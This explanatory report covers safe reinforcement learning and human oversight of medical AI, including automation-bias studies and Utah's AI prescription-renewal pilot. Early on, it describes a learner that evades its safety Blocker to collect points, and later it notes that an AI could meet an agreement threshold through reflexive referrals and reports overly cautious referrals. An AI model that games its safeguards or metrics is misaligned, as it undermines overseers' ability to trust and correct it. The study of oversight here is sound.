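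The learner can also find dangers that the Blocker misses. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the learner repeat an easy level and collect more points. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, until the learner found it could wait to be killed in a corner at the top of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human's labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

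They also give a formula for the human time required:

time = seconds per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per decision and one decision in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the 120 examples of catastrophic decisions that the Blocker needed took about four hours. Once the system had learned to avoid catastrophes, about one decision in 100,000 was catastrophic. If it had been that safe from the start, collecting the same examples would have taken 110 days. For a harder game, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

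In medicine, the checking could take much longer. Suppose a doctor takes 30 seconds to check an insulin dose and one dose in 1,000 is dangerous. Collecting 120 examples of dangerous doses would take 1,000 hours. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, it would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Hospitals could reduce this time by training the Blocker on invented dangerous doses, though it might then miss real ones.

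A last-moment veto also works only when the danger is visible by then. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes of this kind. A veto could stop an overdose, but not kidney damage from weeks of slightly excessive doses, because no single dose looks wrong.

More recent robotics research has reduced the human operator's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most systems of this kind still need an operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It trains a second AI agent to do these jobs and keeps a human as backup.

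### Rare catastrophes and unseen harms

A limit on average harm can permit rare catastrophes. Suppose a hospital counts a death as 100 times as bad as a mild episode of low blood glucose. One policy causes a mild episode in two of every 100 patients. Another causes no mild episodes but kills one patient in 5,000. Both have an average harm of 0.02 per patient, so a limit of 0.02 would allow either.

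The hospital could give death a much greater weight, but the system could still count a death only after observing one. If the system treats 1,000 patients under the second policy, there is an 82% chance that none of them dies. The measured harm would then be zero, and a penalty that depended on it would fall.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter alternative, in which the total harm in each run must stay within the limit with probability 1. A robot that can always stop might meet this requirement, but on a ward, some patients will have low blood glucose under any policy, including no treatment. A more realistic version caps the probability that a patient will ever leave a safe range.

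The model of harm may also be wrong. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gives an example in which the harm is visible, but the system's internal model can't connect it to the action that causes it. The penalty for harm keeps rising without limit, yet the policy stays unsafe because the model doesn't show which action would reduce the harm. A dosing system could fail in this way if its model left out an interaction with another drug.

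### Treatment between check-ups

Patients can deteriorate between checks. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for sepsis that chooses both the treatment and the time of the next check. It aims to keep the patient within a safe range throughout, with a stated probability, by applying a stricter limit at each check. If blood lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, must stay below 8.5 millimoles per litre and could rise by 1.5 before the next check, it must be below 7.0 now. Otherwise, the system needs to change the treatment or check again sooner.

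Wang and colleagues tested several learning methods on a simulated patient, with 500 runs each. The table shows the share of runs that stayed safe.

| Learning method | System chooses when to check | Checks at equal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| CPO (Achiam and colleagues' method) | 100% | 0.6% |
| PCPO, a variant of CPO | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC, with no harm limit | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO, with no harm limit | 3.2% | 0.2% |

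Flexible timing and a harm limit worked well only together. But the simulator represented a single typical patient, and the developers built it from hospital records, which may omit the reasons for a treatment. The experiments also used a fixed safety margin instead of the one in the proof, and measured safety only after the first 20 hours of treatment.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a lactate limit of 8.5 is permissive. Doctors consider anything above 2 abnormal, and patients with levels above 4 have a much higher risk of death, so a critically ill patient could still count as safe. They also acknowledge that their analysis covers only the finished policy, not the exploration that produced it. The method might help developers prepare a system for use on a ward, but it doesn't show how the system could learn safely there.

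### Learning when to monitor patients

*Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) addresses safety during learning. Its system assigns intensive monitoring to patients at home whose health score is at or below a threshold. A higher threshold is safer but costs more and intrudes on more people's lives. The system has to learn how much intensive monitoring helps, and it updates the threshold periodically, for example once a month.

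The system starts with deliberately cautious beliefs, which are weighted as if they came from past observations. Suppose it initially assumes that 80% of patients under intensive monitoring improve, when the true figure is 60%. If that belief counts as 100 observations, 100 real ones will bring the estimate down to 70%. If it counts as 1,000, the same 100 real observations will bring the estimate down only to about 78%, and the threshold will fall much more slowly.

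Tamizholi and colleagues prove that if the cautious beliefs count for enough, the threshold will probably never fall below the best one. In their simulations, the best threshold was 12 and the system started at 16:

| Imaginary observations | Runs in which the threshold ever fell below 12 | Runs in which it ever fell below 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| 100 | 50 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
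| 200 | 25 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 500 | 6 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The approach is appealing because a hospital can choose how cautious to be and see how much that caution slows learning. However, the proof assumes that every initial belief errs on the cautious side, which developers can't be sure of with a new treatment. "Safe" also means only as cautious as the best policy, which weighs the burden of monitoring against the risk of a crisis. If the developers give crises too little weight, even the best policy will be too lax. Tamizholi and colleagues have not yet tested the system on data from real patients, and their model assumes that monitoring helps equally at every level of health.

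### Systems that have learned on people

The clearest examples of systems that learn from their actions on people are those that send messages. In the first HeartSteps trial, 44 adults could receive up to five activity suggestions a day for six weeks, and software decided at random whether to send each one. A suggestion to walk increased steps over the next half hour by 24% on average, but the effect faded over the weeks. A later version used reinforcement learning to adjust each person's chance of getting a suggestion. HeartSteps withheld suggestions when the phone's sensors indicated that the person was driving, which is a simple kind of shield.

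Oralytics, the toothbrushing system, made about 11,000 decisions over 70 days. It kept the chance of sending a message between 20% and 80%, however strong the evidence for or against sending one. This kept it learning and let researchers compare what happened with and without a message. Its score also penalized messages likely to become a burden, much as a score can penalize harm.

Insulin trials have been far more restrictive. Both the Shanghai system and the one compared with senior specialists in 2025 had finished learning before their trials, and doctors reviewed their doses. None of the 16 Shanghai patients had severe low blood glucose, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 17%. Tamizholi and colleagues also cite a proof-of-concept trial by Jafar and colleagues (2024), which used reinforcement learning to personalise insulin doses for high-fat meals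 and aerobic exercise in type 1 diabetes.

### Why messages allow more experiments than treatments

Oralytics made 11,000 decisions about toothbrushing messages. Even thousands of badly judged messages would do little harm, and people could ignore them. If an insulin system made as many decisions and 1% of them caused severe low blood glucose, there would be about 110 emergencies, and nobody could take back the injections.

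Messaging systems can also try each option often without depriving anyone of established care. Both sending a reminder and not sending one are acceptable, so Oralytics could choose each at least 20% of the time. An insulin system could not give 40 units to 20% of the patients who need 10. Messages still need some limits, since one could cause a fatal crash by distracting a driver, and people who get too many may delete an app that was helping them.

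An insulin system could come closer to these conditions if it experimented only with doses that doctors consider equally reasonable, had a shield against gross errors, and needed a doctor's approval for each dose. But the safer the choice of doses, the less their effects are likely to differ, and the more patients it takes to tell them apart. It takes about 200 patients on each dose to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, and about 3,200 on each to distinguish 92% from 90%.

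## How reliably do human supervisors catch an AI's mistakes?

In the insulin trials, a doctor could reject any dose before the patient received it. That protects patients only if the doctor notices the bad doses. In experiments, many doctors accept an AI's wrong answers, sometimes on questions they would have got right on their own. The tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it is called automation bias.

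### Forms of supervision

A supervisor can approve each action before it takes effect, review actions afterwards, check a random sample, or wait for the system to ask for help.

| Form | Errors it can stop | Errors it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Any error the reviewer recognises in time | Errors that look reasonable, and problems the system never mentions |
| Review afterwards | Errors that do harm slowly, such as a wrong long-term prescription | Errors that do harm at once |
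| Random sampling | Repeats of an error that the sample has revealed | Most individual errors |
| Escalation by the system | Errors in cases the system recognises as difficult | Errors the system makes with high confidence |

If a hospital checks 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors in them, it finds only 3.5% of all errors. Sampling is much better at revealing repeated faults. If a fault affects one case in 100, a random sample of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case.

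Some services already use these forms of supervision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. A general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, a medical chatbot, within 15 minutes. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and passes those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This works only if ASHABot correctly identifies the questions it can't answer.

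### The arithmetic of layered checks

If an AI is wrong in a share e of cases and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, the share of errors that reach patients is

e × (1 − c)

If an AI is wrong in 4% of cases and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, uncaught errors affect 1.2% of patients. If the reviewer becomes less vigilant and catches only 30%, they affect 2.8%.

Making an AI more accurate can make its human reviewer less likely to catch the errors that remain. Suppose the developer halves the AI's error rate from 4% to 2%. The reviewer now sees an error in every 50 cases instead of every 25, and so has less reason to look hard. If the reviewer's catch rate drops from 70% to 30% as a result, the share of patients reached by errors rises from 1.2% to 1.4%. Patients benefit only if the reviewer still catches more than 40% of errors.

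But a reviewer who is just as careful as before can have a lower catch rate because the AI now makes fewer obvious errors. Suppose the original 4% consisted of obvious errors in 3% of cases and subtle errors in 1%, and the reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If the developer eliminates the obvious errors, the reviewer's overall catch rate falls from 70% to 10%, but the share of patients reached by errors also falls, from 1.2% to 0.9%.

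Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Two reviewers who each caught 70% of errors independently would leave an error rate of 0.36%. If both were good at catching obvious errors and bad at catching subtle ones, as in the example, the rate would be 0.84%.

Reviewers can also replace a right decision with a wrong one. If they do this in a share f of the cases the AI got right, the final error rate is

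e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

With e at 4%, c at 70% and f at 3%, the result is about 4.1%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology and pharmacy

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

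| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that these figures don't transfer directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases. A real product would err less often, which might make radiologists trust it more.

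A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested readers on a commercial AI's own mistakes. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers typically detected 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated on these images slightly less often with the AI.

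The human check was therefore not independent of the AI. If an AI misses ten cancers, readers with these detection rates would miss about three of them when working alone and six when working with the AI.

The readers handled false alarms better. When the AI had marked a healthy patient as suspicious, they correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time, compared with 21% without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise developers to set their products to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. But extra marks on an image also add work, as readers took 34 seconds when the AI displayed four or more marks and 25 seconds when it displayed none.

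Pharmacists were harder to mislead. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with a reference image. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of wrong drugs. When an AI wrongly approved the drug, they rejected it 76.7% of the time, or 83.3% if the AI also displayed its uncertainty. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so those rates differ by just two decisions, with 23 of 30 correct in one group and 25 of 30 in the other.

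Overall, the pharmacists made the right decision 91.3% of the time without AI and 93% to 94% with it, even though the AI's advice was wrong in 21% of cases. One reason may be that a pharmacist can check a pill against a picture in seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

### Faulty advice from language models

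NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors, while the researchers inserted serious mistakes into some of the other group's advice. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The group with the flawed advice did significantly worse, so training and the freedom to ignore the AI were evidently not enough to protect them.

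Errors can also get through when a person must approve an AI's message before it is sent. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct them adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%, which is close to the pessimistic figure in the calculation above.

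Reviewers do much better when they already know what the draft should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinician checking the note has usually just had the conversation it describes. Omissions are still harder to spot than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong.

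Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors in real clinics were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. A warning that makes doctors more suspicious of AI could therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

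### An AI that takes the history

Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested an arrangement where an AI interviews the patient and a doctor makes the decisions. Their system, g-AMIE, used text chat to question actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, and was told not to give a diagnosis or advice. It then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor could edit both, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

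The doctors also reviewed drafts by two human groups who worked under the same restrictions, one of less experienced doctors and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewers didn't know who had written each draft. By an automated rating, the leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the AI's cases, 53.3% of the less experienced doctors' and 63.3% of the other group's.

The reviewing doctors accepted the AI's message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after editing it. Their edits improved the AI's diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. This is the problem in the second formula, where a reviewer spoils decisions that were already right.

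Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers did consistently correct details the AI had invented. Many edits only shortened the AI's long notes, and the doctors who edited may have had different aims from those who rated the results. The human groups had no special training in the restricted format, and text chat probably suited the AI better than it suited them.

Reviewing took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study. Doctors still found it tiring, partly because the notes were long.

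### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, AI checks the clinicians' work rather than the reverse. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, examine the patient and make every decision. A tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads their notes in the background. It displays green if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinician, Njeri, says the tool helped her spot a child's illness she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

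*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinical officers with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

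At first, officers often ignored the alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as for officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached the officers and told them how they compared with their colleagues, and the figure fell to 20%. In the month before this campaign, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that chance could easily explain.

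A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, treatment failure was estimated to be less likely with the tool, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

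The officers in the trial also left a lot of good advice unused. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly. In 71.6% of cases, the experts considered the officer's response unjustified. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

When the AI checks the clinician's work, its failures do less harm, because if it misses an error, the patient gets the same care they would have had without it. This holds only if clinicians don't start to rely on the tool and examine patients less carefully.

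### Loss of skill

A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, summarised by HMP Global Learning Network, looked at doctors in Poland who used AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Given the statistical uncertainty, the drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

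The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, which reports 795 examinations before and 648 after. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an interview The Hospitalist also carried, that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed at the clinics could be responsible. The doctors may also have kept their skill but got used to searching less carefully.

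Either explanation would be a problem for supervision, which depends on people catching what the AI misses. A faulty AI also becomes harder to switch off, because the doctors who take over may perform worse than they did before they started using it.

In Kenya, by contrast, the officers seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts and hardly changed among the others. The officers who saw the alerts may have become better clinicians, or just better at writing notes that didn't set them off. An AI that comments after the clinician has decided might preserve skill better than one that points to the answer first, but nobody has compared the two directly.

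### What might make reviewers more reliable

A hospital can slip deliberate mistakes, or seeded errors, into a reviewer's queue. Airport security software similarly adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. If an AI errs in one case in 1,000, a doctor who reviews 100 cases a day will see a real error about once every ten working days. Two seeded errors a day would give the doctor far more practice and give the hospital 100 results within ten weeks. If the doctor caught 70 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 60% and 78%.

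If a doctor approved a planted error, software would have to withdraw it before it reached a patient. The experiments with planted errors show that this method can measure vigilance, but not that planting errors regularly maintains it. A doctor who comes to expect errors might also reject more good advice.

In a blinded second read, another clinician decides without seeing the AI's answer, and a third person settles any disagreement. Having one doctor decide before looking at the AI's answer isn't enough. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had altered. When radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases. When they had already made a correct assessment, they still changed it to match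 the altered advice in 33.9% of cases.

Both figures fell by about half when the radiologists had heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But they always used the heatmaps in the last round, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

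A blinded read takes as much work as managing without the AI, so a hospital could reserve it for a random sample and for the most dangerous decisions.

Warnings from other AI models may help physicians catch an AI's mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three other models rated its advice on that case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light would be less useful for mistakes that all the models tend to make.

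There is little evidence for any particular limit on caseload, and the trials described here didn't vary how many AI decisions a person had to check. Residents with heavier workloads did worse in the ROSTERS trial, and reviewers may well do the same. If a proper check takes three minutes, a doctor can do 160 in an eight-hour day without a break. Assigning 400 would leave 72 seconds for each.

Reviewers should also be independent of the vendor. A reviewer who works for the vendor, as in Utah's prescription programme, has a reason to approve doubtful decisions, because each rejection makes the product look worse. There seems to be no direct test of how much this matters. The two Kenyan studies don't provide one, because they measured different outcomes.

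### Does supervision mainly assign blame?

A hospital can require a doctor to sign off on hundreds of AI decisions a day, knowing that the doctor can't examine them all. If one of those decisions harms a patient, the doctor is on record as having approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. The vendor and the hospital may then have less reason to fix the AI.

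Approval records can't show whether supervisors checked the AI's work. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of AI-written notes unedited. Some may not have read the notes, while others may have read them and found nothing to correct.

Even imperfect supervision prevents some harm. A reviewer who catches only 30% of an AI's errors protects three of every ten patients whom those errors would have affected. Reviewers may also be more careful when they feel responsible. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that automation bias can decrease when people feel accountable for their decisions.

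Accountability can have that effect only if reviewers have enough time and can reject the AI's advice without being penalised for slowing things down. If a proper check takes three minutes but the hospital's workload allows a doctor only 72 seconds, it is unfair to blame the doctor for missing an error, and the hospital should answer for it.

A hospital could seed errors into an AI's output to help determine whether its human review is a formality. If reviewers catch 70% of the seeded errors, the hospital has some basis for relying on review. If they catch 10%, an AI with a 4% error rate still harms or endangers up to 3.6% of patients, and the hospital should judge the AI almost as if it were acting alone.

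## What happened when Utah tied an AI's independence to its agreement with doctors?

In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement that lets an AI renew prescriptions, with doctors checking less of its work as its record grows. The AI belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. By October 2026, the state had approved medical AI pilots by at least four other companies, and one of those systems writes first prescriptions for acne.

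Utah normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time. The agency responsible for the rule has to agree. For Doctronic, the state's licensing division promised not to take action over the AI's renewals as long as the company kept to the agreement. The state can't waive federal law, and harmed patients can still sue.

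### How the AI renews a prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, describes each step of a prescription renewal. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the details against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

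The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for asthma, diabetes and depression, and blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4 per renewal.

When the pilot was announced in January 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure comes from the company's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study was weak evidence that the AI could judge whether a drug someone has taken for years still suits them.

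### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement reduces supervision in three phases, and each phase adds measures to the earlier ones.

| Phase | Cases | Doctors' review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
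| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, speed |

The agreement doesn't set a required score on any of these measures. The state has since said that the AI must show consistent safety in phase one and that the office must approve the move to phase two. The office therefore has to use its judgement, much as a residency committee does when deciding whether to let a resident work with less supervision. The office can consider how serious the disagreements were, but nobody outside it can tell in advance what result would keep the AI in phase one.

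Utah's second agreement, with Legion Health, was more precise. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) dates it to mid-March 2026. Legion's AI renews a narrower set of psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, and hands the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, or pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to agree with physicians more than 98% of the time in phase one and more than 99% in phase two, so the company and the public know the standard in advance.

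### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions per drug group?

Published accounts differ on whether the 250 refers to patients or prescriptions, because the state changed the rule. The original agreement counts the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

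The new rule is much better for drugs that few patients request. Suppose 4% of the first 250 requests were for blood thinners. Under the old rule, doctors would have checked ten of them before the AI began renewing blood thinners without prior approval. Even if the AI got all ten right, its true error rate for these drugs could be as high as 26%. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the new groups match those classes, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups leave phase one.

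The count has also changed from patients to prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. So 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

Accounts of phase two also differ. The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, and the state repeated in April 2026 that a clinician would review phase-two prescriptions soon after the AI issued them. The office's list of changes to the contract doesn't mention this requirement, so it presumably still stands. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, and Dinsmore also describes sampling about 10% after the first 250, but a 10% sample belongs to phase three.

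### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. A doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for new drug interactions or check that the treatment still works, and a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment could stay on an outdated drug for years. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supported the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

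The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was still in phase one, so a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board should have discussed its recommendation in a public meeting. They invited the board to examine the results and future proposals. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

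The state's reply reasonably answers the worry that patients were in danger that April, as long as the reviewing doctors were catching the AI's mistakes. It is much less convincing about phases two and three, when a patient may take the drug before anyone reviews the decision, or nobody may review it at all.

The board's letter has a weakness too, because it compares the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get. In ordinary primary care, a doctor covering for a colleague often approves renewals from a queue with little individual review. Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, adds in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that many patients struggle to see a doctor, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions hardly change over time. Mello therefore thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than outright dismissal.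 The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, lists Mello among the state's advisers.

### What the AI can't see in the patient's records

Two weeks after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed one of the critics' main complaints, that the AI may lack important medical information. The AI knows what pharmacies have dispensed and what the patient tells it, but it may not know that a recent blood test showed failing kidneys or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last month.

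The office considered three options:

1. Require Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or, failing that, give the patient a free video appointment with a clinician.
2. Recommend one of these to every patient, and record the reason if the patient declines.
3. Change nothing.

The office chose the second option. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could shut out the people who would benefit most from the service. It also pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a prescriber's authorisation, using only the pharmacy's records.

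The office conceded that this comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist usually talks to the patient in person and may know them, and missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews. The office still considered the added risk modest, partly because the drug list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the end of the same memorandum, which proposes laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and then have a doctor's review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. These rules are sensible, and for the riskiest drugs they come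 close to the strict requirement the office had just rejected.

The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can cause dangerous ones. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list, even though experts the state consulted before launch had already removed some. Involving the boards earlier would probably have made the list safer from the start.

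### Who answers for a bad renewal?

Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked the company to delete the first clause and to stop applying the cap to renewals. The office now prohibits companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves.

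Every renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name. According to the office's published answers, the licensing standards for the doctors responsible are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This spares the doctor blame for a decision they didn't make, but it also means the doctor's name on the prescription protects patients less than they might assume.

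### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months, all of them from phase one. Fierce Healthcare reports the percentages, which would work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| The AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First reviewer agreed | 655 |
| | First reviewer wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
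| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor (280) | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of the two reviewers approved 97%. The 91% is the better measure of agreement because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had not approved, which could raise the figure but not lower it. If two doctors had reviewed every case and both had to approve, the figure could not have been higher than 91%.

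With referrals included, the first reviewer agreed with the AI on 848 of 1,000 requests, or about 85%. Most of the other cases did not involve an obvious danger. In 87 the AI had been too cautious, and in 65 the doctor wanted more information before deciding.

Even 97% agreement would fall short of the 98% that Legion's AI needs in its first phase. The shortfall may be due as much to Legion's high pass mark as to Doctronic's AI. In its presentation to the medical board, the State of Utah reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors reviewing renewals agree only about nine times in ten, a second doctor would not reach 98% either. Legion's narrower range of drugs may produce fewer disputes. If it doesn't, Legion's AI could still pass by referring every doubtful case to a human, or because its reviewers tend to go along with its recommendations.

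A high agreement rate would not prove that the renewals were right, because the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and both reviewers could all approve a drug the patient should no longer take.

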